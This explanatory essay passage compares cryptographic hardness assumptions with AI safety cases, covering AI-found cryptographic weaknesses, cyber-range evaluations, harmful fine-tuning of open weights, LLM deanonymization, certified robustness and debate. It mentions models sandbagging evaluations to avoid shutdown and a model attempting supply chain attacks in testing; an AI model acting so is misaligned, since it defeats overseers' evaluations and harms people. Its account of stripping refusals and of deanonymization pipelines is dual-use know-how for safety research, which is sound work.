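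A failed attack is stronger evidence of security when more effort went into it. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they put into each. If they do, confidence in a hardness assumption could rest on a record of serious attempts instead of a general impression that experts have tried to break it. Such a record would have shown how little work was going into attacking Rainbow.

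CIRG has 21 members by its own list, including Vadim Lyubashevsky, who helped design both Kyber and Dilithium. Its members know the subject as well as anyone, though some have an interest in lattice cryptography surviving. But the group also urged NIST to standardize systems based on other mathematics, even less efficient ones, which suggests its members weren't only trying to protect their own designs.

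### Weaknesses that nobody has described

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing systems at risk. It didn't name the companies or the algorithms, and Sabin noted that it didn't say whether these discoveries went beyond what was already public. In a joint statement, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use.

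The NSA's advisory came two days after Anthropic's papers, and some reporters connected them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the advisory as a response to the lattice research. That was a natural guess, but it would have been an odd response, since the NSA was urging people to move faster to ML-KEM, one of the standards the research had called into question.

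Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI corrected the story in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the US government. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

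OpenAI and Anthropic have not said which systems their discoveries affect. Nobody has said whether the discoveries weaken some mathematical assumptions or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). It's also unclear how much computation an attack would take, whether it would need a quantum computer, and whether the two companies found the same thing.

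The problem seems most likely to lie in systems based on factoring and discrete logarithms, but this is a guess from the government's advice, and the problem could be confined to a few special cases. The common hash functions are probably safe, because NIST's standards include SLH-DSA, which relies entirely on hash functions. A flaw in AES also seems unlikely, because the government's remedy is to replace public-key algorithms, which would not fix AES.

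Weaknesses can differ greatly in severity. Suppose, for example, that somebody learned to factor every number as fast as is already possible for numbers of certain convenient forms. One constant in the formula behind the factoring table would drop from 1.92 to 1.53. RSA-2048 would then be about as hard to break as a 1,200-bit key is now, which is about 1,900 times the work of the September record. A government could probably do that much computation, but users could protect themselves for a while with longer keys. A polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary computers would be far worse, because it could make longer keys almost useless, as Shor's algorithm does, and attackers wouldn't have to build a new machine first.

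Johnson reads a little too much into the joint statement in thinking it strongly suggests that the companies aren't close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography. An attack that took a government six months per key would be neither widespread nor an immediate threat to the public, but an embassy would still care about it very much.

The companies' plans may be a better guide to how serious the weaknesses are than the words they use to describe them. Both are moving their post-quantum migration up from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Even the 2029 target of Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft was already considered fast. Rushing a migration is expensive and disruptive, so the two companies, which know what the weaknesses are, evidently take them seriously. They may also be acting out of caution, or may want to set an example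 after a week of bad publicity.

*Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon and Apple joined OpenAI and others in urging a fast move. The UK's NCSC called for urgent action but within its existing timelines, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

### A defence built for a different attacker

Cryptographers designed the post-quantum standards to resist quantum computers, but the standards also helped against AI mathematicians. Shor's algorithm had broken both factoring and discrete logarithms, so the replacements had to come from other parts of mathematics. When AI systems then found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography, a tested alternative was already in OpenSSL and most people's browsers. Without the concern about quantum computers, governments would have had no replacement to recommend in December 2026.

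Most designers of hybrid key exchange kept the elliptic curve in case ML-KEM failed, and considered the curve more dependable. If the undisclosed weaknesses turn out to affect elliptic curves, ML-KEM will protect those connections instead, a benefit of the hybrid design that few people expected.

The models that found weaknesses in deployed cryptography were also attacking lattices, and it was partly luck that they did not find a practical attack there instead. The migration would then have been replacing sound systems with broken ones, and the governments with the earliest deadlines would have been the worst off. The inventories and the work on cryptographic agility would have helped either way, since an organization needs to know where its cryptography is whichever algorithm fails.

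The post-quantum migration is a weaker precedent for the timing of attacks found by AI. A quantum computer that can break RSA will take years to build, companies announce their progress, and researchers can propose milestones to watch for. A mathematical discovery can be completed in secret, and if it works on ordinary computers, an attacker can use it immediately. In that case Z in Mosca's inequality, the time until an attacker can decrypt, might already be zero.

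Attacks found by AI systems matter most for signatures. Suppliers have delayed post-quantum signatures partly because everyone expected some warning before a quantum computer arrived. An attack found by an AI system may come without warning, and a forged software update can do its damage in a day. Traffic recorded for later decryption was the more urgent problem when the attacker needed a quantum computer, but an attacker with an efficient method for ordinary computers could start by forging signatures. Organizations that finished migrating their key exchange and treated certificates as less urgent may have to change their priorities.

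### Whether to publish

Anthropic gave its lattice results to several members of CIRG on 16 November, two weeks before it published them. Word of them got out before publication. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and claims by researchers that they had seen the findings.

The main paper's title came out through guessing. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had been briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to generate plausible titles and hashed them until one matched. Plain RSA is vulnerable to the same kind of guessing, and adding randomness prevents it in both cases. Hoskinson could have added a long random string to the title before hashing it.

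When Aaronson told his blog readers that he knew something was coming, people attacked him for spreading rumours. He could not understand why Anthropic didn't release the paper once the rumours began, since the attack was no danger to anyone. It's hard to disagree, because an attack that needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations won't help a criminal, and the silence left room for much worse stories about RSA and the banks. Publication didn't end the confusion. The headline of the Associated Press article *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026) also included the claim that this encryption "protects the internet", which is true of ML-KEM but would have alarmed most readers more than the mathematics justified.

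Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the undisclosed weaknesses and won't publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. The argument for this secrecy is that replacing cryptography takes years. If a practical attack became public, attackers could use it at once, while hospitals and power companies would still be locating the old keys in their systems.

Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define modern encryption security in the 1980s, supports holding back discoveries that threaten systems in use, so that people have time to respond. But in her Fortune article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she distinguishes this caution about disclosure from slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attack. Governments can't assume that mathematical ideas will stay inside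 one country or a handful of companies, so slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from finding the same things. The article discloses that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption and would suffer if people lost faith in lattices.

Anthropic and OpenAI cite her article in their own defence, and they too have an interest, since any restriction on AI research into cryptography would target them. Her argument is still good, but it weakens the case for secrecy. If adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway, keeping the details private only delays them for a limited time. The two companies found their weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too. Google's secret circuit for attacking elliptic curves had a public rival within seven months, and the people who built the rival had the advantage of knowing that it was possible, as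 attackers now do here.

The companies could probably say more without helping attackers much. A bank can't plan properly if it doesn't know whether the weakness is in RSA, elliptic curves or some rarer system, or whether longer keys would help in the meantime. Naming the system would tell attackers where to look, but anyone with a capable model will try RSA and elliptic curves first. If the discovery concerns factoring, the companies could publish the factors of a challenge number that nobody else can factor, which would show how strong the attack is without revealing the method. Publishing them would also cause a lot of panic, which may be why the government would rather they didn't.

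Both companies are also strengthening the safeguards on their models, including those they sell, so that the models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This may delay some attackers, but it may also hinder university cryptographers, who test systems by trying to break them and whose requests look much like an attacker's. CIRG had asked the companies to work more closely with those researchers, and the safeguards will make that harder unless the companies give the researchers special access.

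## What happens to AI safety arguments that rest on the system being too weak to do harm?

AI developers have often assumed limits on what their own products can do, much as cryptographers assume limits on what an attacker can do. Until recently, the main reason to think a new model was safe to release was that it couldn't do much harm even in the wrong hands. Such a model was treated as a bounded system, meaning one that people assume lacks some dangerous capability. Like a hardness assumption in cryptography, that assumption can be reasonable when someone first relies on it and false a year later.

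### Safety cases

A developer can present this reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Safety cases go back to 1965, when Britain introduced them for its nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system leaves service.

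*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how AI developers could argue that their systems are safe. It sorts the possible arguments by analogy with the reasons a robber might not steal a diamond: he is in jail, he is honest, the head of a security company vouches for the diamond's safety, or, in the simplest case, he is an infant who can't walk yet. The infant corresponds to an *inability argument*, which claims that the AI system is not capable enough to cause the harm. The argument should hold even if someone copies the system to an unmonitored server and gives it plenty of computing power.

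To make an inability argument, a developer has to support six claims:

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has listed the ways in which users or the AI system itself could cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed *proxy tasks*, which are safe to run and which any system capable of those attacks could also do.
3. The AI system fails the proxy tasks, even after training on examples of how to do them.
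4. That training would have brought out the ability if the system had it.
5. The system will go on failing while it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is about as good at thinking of attacks as the real attackers.

The second claim serves as a reduction. Rabin proved that anyone who can break his cryptosystem can factor N, and the red team maintains that any AI system that can carry out the attack can do the proxy tasks. The third claim takes the place of the assumption that factoring is hard. Unlike Rabin, the red team has no proof, only its members' judgement that the tasks are a good substitute for the attack.

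Clymer and colleagues thought developers could make strong inability arguments at the time, but not for long. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also forecasts that early safety cases will rely on inability and later ones will need something else.

### One argument from top to bottom

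Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. They wrote it as a template, so a developer would fill in the details for a particular model. It starts from a broad claim and divides it until each piece is small enough to test:

1. The broad claim is that deploying the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. The template splits this into conventional attacks and novel ones. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the developer promises to watch for them and to take the model offline if necessary.
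2. Conventional attacks are divided into *risk models*, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the model can't raise this person to the next level of skill, that of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
3. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. In such a challenge, the solver has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Ideally, the developer sets the pass mark by giving the same challenges to real people at each level of skill.
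4. The developer then runs the model on the challenges, alone, with some human supervision, or as an assistant to a person. If it stays below the apprentice's mark every time, the developer can conclude that this risk model is of no concern.

After doing this for every risk model on the list, the developer can claim that conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk.

The template also lists "defeaters", ways a step could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model is bad at. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete. A company that discovers a problem after release will be reluctant to withdraw a profitable product. Goemans and colleagues assume several claims of completeness without evidence, and offer the template as a proof of concept rather than a guarantee.

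The template tells developers to test the easiest risk models, on the working assumption that a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumption is less reliable for AI systems than for people, who usually learn the basics first. An AI system's abilities are less even, and it may fail an easy task for a reason unrelated to the difficulty of the attack.

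### The same logic in company rules

AI companies' safety frameworks contain a shorter version of this argument. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of severe harm it tracks. A model below High needs no special safeguards against that harm, because OpenAI considers it too weak to add much to what attackers can already do. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. In the 2025 version, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

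In August 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that every model they had evaluated was well below High in cybersecurity. Thirteen months later, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

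OpenAI could therefore no longer argue that its model was too weak to do harm, and had to defend the release on other grounds. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI adds that Astra is better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. These claims are about how the model will behave, and a user who gets past the refusals can still use all of its abilities.

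### What a failed test shows

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can. A failure is much harder to interpret, because it shows only that one model, with particular tools and instructions, didn't succeed in the attempts the test budget covered. In cryptography, "no known attack" has the same weakness, but people have worked on factoring for decades, while a company may have only weeks to test a model before release.

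Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack once in 20 tries on average, and each try is independent. An evaluator who runs it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who runs it a hundred times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Wallace and colleagues made an estimate of this kind for gpt-oss, a model they were preparing to release, and found that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of their professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts unnoticed. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert somebody.

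Evaluators call it *underelicitation* when a test brings out less than the model can do. Goemans and colleagues distinguish two causes, and the ordinary one is that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. A thorough attempt gives the model tools such as a web browser, adds software that helps it plan and keep track of its work, trains it on similar tasks, and repeats these steps until further effort brings little improvement. Even after such an attempt, a government may be able to bring out more by training the model on a private collection of software flaws that the evaluators lack.

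The other cause is *sandbagging*, where the model deliberately does badly, perhaps to avoid being shut down. The usual check is to train the model on human demonstrations of the task and see whether its score jumps. Clymer and colleagues consider this the best available evidence of inability, but they also list ways it can fail. For example, the model might be able to do the task only by a different method from the one demonstrated. They put less weight on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, because a model that never finds the right approach gets no reward to learn from.

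Since no test is thorough enough, developers need a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest also testing models on easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can manage only the simplest version, a modest improvement in tools or training probably won't make it dangerous. Their example of a comfortable margin is GPT-2, a 2019 model that often drifted off topic within a page.

Cryptographers use margins too, but they have a formula for estimating roughly how much more work factoring RSA-2048 would take than the current factoring record did. Nobody has a formula like that for AI systems. An evaluator can report that a model solved the second of four tasks but can't calculate how much more training, or how many more months, it would take to solve the fourth.

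### From April to December

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that the models can attack without harming anyone. Its 2026 results show how quickly a safety margin based on a model's weakness can disappear.

The first range that a model completed was "The Last Ones", a small company network with weak defences. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

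Three of the ten runs left no margin at all, and the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, so the overall average of 22 does not show a reliable margin of ten steps. The runs were also limited to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and results were still improving when they reached that limit. AISI expected better scores with a higher limit, so the April figures were an underestimate even for the model it tested.

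Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through to reach the machinery, so AISI warned that the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. In May, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The Decoder adds that the new version finished The Last Ones in six of ten.

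In April, AISI said it didn't know whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network. To find out what later models could do, it spent five months building one called Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. It has three separately managed groups of computers and accounts, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated machine for administrators. Unlike in earlier test networks, the builders did not plant a way in.

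Each model started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no account on it. The model had to recover the stored password hash of the chief administrator in the research division. On Windows, an attacker can often use such a hash in place of the password.

| Reported | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
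| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the models' success a rapid advance since April. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

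*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several test conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the computers, but no security team was watching. One of Windows' main defences for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

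The router mistake made the network easier than AISI intended, but it isn't a good reason to dismiss the result. AISI left that gap despite expert help, and most companies take less care and have networks full of old equipment and forgotten accounts. The lack of human defenders matters more, because a median run lasted most of a day and a competent security team might have noticed it and cut it off. But AISI also noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human adviser could have helped the models do better, so the test may understate what they can do.

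A September evaluation by the security company Irregular had been less alarming. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the abilities Irregular observed did not extend to fully hardened targets. AISI's result doesn't strictly contradict this, since a network with no defenders and a faulty router may not count as fully hardened. But anyone who had taken the September finding as a limit on what Astra could do would have been unpleasantly surprised in December.

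None of this refutes an inability argument about an older model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, and a developer could still cite that, much as Rabin's theorem still applies to attackers with ordinary computers. A developer who builds a stronger model has to make a new argument for it, as OpenAI did. The owner of a network is in a worse position, because the network's safety depends on the best model that any attacker can get. A hospital, for example, can't rely on last year's models having been too weak to break in if this year's are strong enough.

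Attackers can download models whose developers publish them and switch off the safeguards, which they can't simply do with GPT-6.2 Astra. In August, AISI found that published models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in its cyber tests, and about seven months behind on The Last Ones. The Decoder reports that AISI thought it might be slightly underestimating the published models. If the gap stays the same, a freely available model could solve something like Zero Energy in the first half of 2027.

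### Weights that nobody can recall

A trained model consists of a huge list of numbers called *weights*. A developer that keeps the weights private can add safeguards after release or withdraw the model, but once it publishes them, anyone can keep a copy and change it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes models with published weights as having "no undo button". An argument that such a model is too weak to do harm must therefore cover whatever people will do to the weights later, including with methods that don't exist yet.

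Wallace and colleagues tried to deal with this before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Most developers had tested how often a model refused harmful requests, which shows little about what it can do once someone has removed the refusals. Wallace and colleagues instead played the part of an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch:

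1. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and its general abilities stayed intact.
2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert material, including laboratory instructions into which another model had inserted errors for it to find.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, blocking websites that contained the solutions.

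Wallace and colleagues then compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High threshold. In biology, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests, lower on the others, and about the same on a set of outside tests. In cybersecurity, it scored lower on the challenges, and neither model completed any of five cyber ranges without hints. Since even the modified model was roughly as weak as o3 or weaker, they judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and this judgment helped OpenAI decide to publish it.

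This inability argument is better than most because it tests what an attacker could turn the model into. But Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, and Clymer and colleagues consider that method's failure weaker evidence of inability. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their supporting software was simple, and that they did not restore the dangerous biology texts OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

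The reasons for gpt-oss's failures in cybersecurity are also less reassuring than its scores. It often misjudged time limits, abandoned promising approaches too early, or had trouble using its tools. Those are general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, and people building AI agents work on them every day. Better software around the model could fix a few of them without teaching it anything about hacking.

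Researchers have looked for ways to make a model's weights resist harmful training. In the setting of *A Few Steps Further* (2026), the attacker controls the data, method and length of the training, and wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still generally useful. The defender wins by preventing either outcome, for instance by making the model stop working when someone trains it to be harmful. The paper examines why these defences weaken when the attacker keeps training.

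Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start may work better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out texts about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as defences added after the main training did. OpenAI tried a cruder version, roughly halving several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's performance in biology. Even a tenfold improvement is modest by cryptographic standards. If it means the attacker needs ten times as much training, it adds a little over three bits of security.

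Published weights resemble the encrypted traffic in a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, because the attacker already has a copy that the developer cannot take back, and can wait for better methods. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so the damage may spread beyond the released model.

But old weights lose their value to attackers as better open models are released. An attacker who wants a capable AI system in 2028 doesn't need gpt-oss and will probably use the best open model available then. So the inability argument for gpt-oss only has to hold until something at least as dangerous is freely available. By contrast, a recorded diplomatic message may be the only source of the information in it, so an attacker who wants that information has to decrypt the message. Mosca's X, the time the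 protection must last, is months or a few years for gpt-oss, compared with decades for a hospital record.

Comparing a new model's risk with that of models already public makes a single release easier to defend. But each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than existing ones, and after ten such releases the total increase may be large. Wallace and colleagues point this out and recommend considering absolute risk too. They also warn that even small open models might one day reach the High threshold, in which case no comparison with existing models would make the release safe.

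### Text that nobody can take back

People who post under a pseudonym have also relied on the limits of those who might identify them. Investigators could often work out who someone was from hints about their job, town and hobbies, but it took hours of skilled work, so they did it only for important targets. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) calls this protection "practical obscurity" and shows that it no longer works.

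The first experiment used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from their data, and an AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly, got 25 wrong and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

A larger experiment matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts in four stages:

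1. A language model summarizes what each account reveals about its owner.
2. A search program compares the summaries and picks the 100 accounts most like the profile.
3. A stronger model examines those and chooses the best match, or none.
4. The model states how confident it is, and the attacker ignores matches below a chosen level.

At a threshold where 99% of the guesses were right, this method found 45.1% of the accounts. An older statistical method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings, found 0.1%.

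In the experiment most relevant to old posts, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later set, discarding a year's worth in between so that the two sets wouldn't discuss the same events. They tried to match 5,000 earlier sets to the right ones among 10,000 later sets, and matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. From what they call a coarse extrapolation, they estimated that the attack would still match about 35% at 90% precision among a million candidates.

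These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful person. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying very hard to hide, and two halves of one account are more alike than two accounts that a person has deliberately kept apart. Lermen and colleagues accept that this affects the share of people they found, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over better, because an attacker can name only the people the model matches with high confidence.

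Newer models need less text to identify an author. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that they can sometimes name the author of a single piece of writing, or the username behind Reddit comments, with no other information. It tested them on peer reviews whose authorship had never been public, so they couldn't have remembered the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 did considerably better than Claude Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), models identified an anonymized paper's author from a short list of candidates 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers.

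Writers can protect new text to some extent. The November study found that models could name the author of only 1% to 4% of the public peer reviews that a detector had flagged as AI-generated. Rewriting a post with AI may therefore hide the author's style, but it won't hide the facts in the post, and Lermen and colleagues' method depends mainly on what people say. It's too late to protect a comment from 2015, because other people may have archived it.

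Old posts are a closer match to harvested ciphertext than old weights are. The secret they hold, the author's identity, doesn't go out of date, because a whistleblower may be in danger for as long as the employer or government remembers. Each new model gives an attacker another chance to uncover it, and deleting the original post doesn't help. In Mosca's inequality, Z is the time left until an attacker can break the protection. For many of these people it is already zero, and they had no warning that it was falling.

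Unlike encryption, pseudonymity never came with a guarantee that stated an adversary class and a hardness assumption. Pseudonymous users depended on the cost of skilled work, as the owners of 1,024-bit RSA keys did before AI agents could adapt factoring software. A correct decryption is also usually easy to recognize, but a model may name the wrong author, and then a stranger gets the blame.

Some text is safe in Shannon's sense, because it reveals too little to identify its author however much computing power the attacker has. Picking out one account among 89,000 takes between 16 and 17 bits of information, so if a post reveals less than that about its author, even the strongest model can't be sure who wrote it. Lermen and colleagues' experiment with film discussions is consistent with this. Allowing one wrong guess in ten, they could match 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in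 both sets of posts, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who has spent years describing their job, their city and their favourite films is probably no longer hard to find, though a person who once posted a remark about a popular film still is.

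## Which proofs proposed for AI safety depend on a limited attacker?

A developer has to make a new inability argument for each stronger model, so some researchers want safety guarantees whose proofs would hold for any model. Most of their proposals still assume some limit on the attacker or the AI system. A robustness certificate assumes a limit on how much an attacker can change an image, some debate protocols assume a limit on how much a lying AI system can compute, and formal verification assumes that a system can affect the world only in certain ways. Cryptographers have also proved that certain defences can't work if the defender's computing power is limited.

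### How far an attacker can move an image

An attacker can often alter a photo so slightly that people see no difference but a neural network mislabels it. By 2019 researchers had proposed many defences, and better attacks had broken most of them. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee for a method that works with any image classifier. The method adds random noise to each of many copies of the image, classifies each one, and returns the most common label.

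Each colour value in the image runs from 0 to 1, and its noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the classifier gives a noisy copy the top label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. The size of an attacker's change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. The top label then stays the same for every change smaller than

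R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula comes from working out the least helpful classifier that fits those probabilities. Say the top label is "cat" and the runner-up is "dog":

1. Draw a line from the original image in the direction of the attacker's change, and measure distances along it in units of σ. The noise along this line follows a standard bell curve centred on the original image.
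2. The worst classifier answers "cat" for every noisy copy less than 1.28 units along the line, which covers 90% of the bell curve, and "dog" for the rest. With any other arrangement, the attacker's change would do less damage.
3. The attacker moves the image by s units, and the bell curve moves with it. The probability of "cat" falls to Φ(1.28 − s), and the probability of "dog" rises to Φ(−1.28 + s).
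4. The two are equal when s = 1.28. One unit is 0.5, so this is a change of 0.64.

The proof assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power, so a quantum computer or a superhuman AI system has no advantage. In practice, the guarantee has two small gaps. First, nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the user estimates it from a sample and accepts a small chance, say one in a thousand, that a certificate is wrong. Second, the noise usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, and an attacker who could predict its output might skew the estimate.

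The certificate covers only changes up to a size of 0.64. A change of that size can move one colour value by 163 of its 255 brightness steps, or a thousand values by 5 steps each. But a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and brightening every one by a single step, which nobody would notice, is a change of 1.52, more than twice the certified radius. The classifier may still label the image correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same two probabilities would give a different answer, so certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about the classifier.

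On ImageNet, a standard image test set, their best classifiers in 2019 were correct and certified on 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but on only 12% at a radius of 3. By 2022 Carlini and colleagues had reached 71% at a radius of 0.5 by using another AI model to remove the noise before classifying. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that certify regions of other shapes, which allow larger changes in some directions than in others. It also reports negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

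Goldreich distrusts this kind of assumption because it limits the attacker's strategy. The certificate is useful against an attacker who has to keep the change small, but an attacker who can submit any picture has no reason to stay within the radius. For chatbots, even defining a small change is hard, since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

### Proofs and arguments

Other proposals deal with AI systems that may lie to the people checking their work. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have studied a similar situation in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. They call a protocol a *proof* if no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of getting a false statement accepted, and an *argument* if this holds only for provers with limited computing power.

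The protocol for showing that two graphs match is a proof, because no amount of computing will produce a relabelling that doesn't exist.

A typical argument relies on a hash function. Suppose the prover has done a calculation with a million steps. It encodes the steps so that any mistake would spoil many entries, arranges the entries in a tree of hashes, and sends the verifier only the top hash. The verifier then asks for a few entries at random, and the prover reveals them along with the hashes that connect them to the top. This works because the prover had to fix all the entries before it knew which ones the verifier would ask for. A prover who could find different messages with the same hash could wait for the verifier's requests and then reveal entries chosen to pass the check.

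Arguments can be much shorter than proofs, and many are already in use. They are riskier when the prover is an advanced AI system, because the people relying on the guarantee may not know what the system can compute.

### Debate and its theorem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests using a second AI system to catch the first one's lies. Two systems, both trained to win, answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave more true and useful information. The hope is that this would let people supervise systems that know far more than they do.

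Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 16. The answer is six, but Alice says seven:

1. She has to divide her total between the two halves, and says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second number.
2. Alice says there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second number again.
3. Alice says there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob challenges the second.
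4. Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge checks, finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge only has to add and to test whether one number is prime. For primes up to 2ⁿ the debate takes about n rounds, although listing them all would take exponentially long. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

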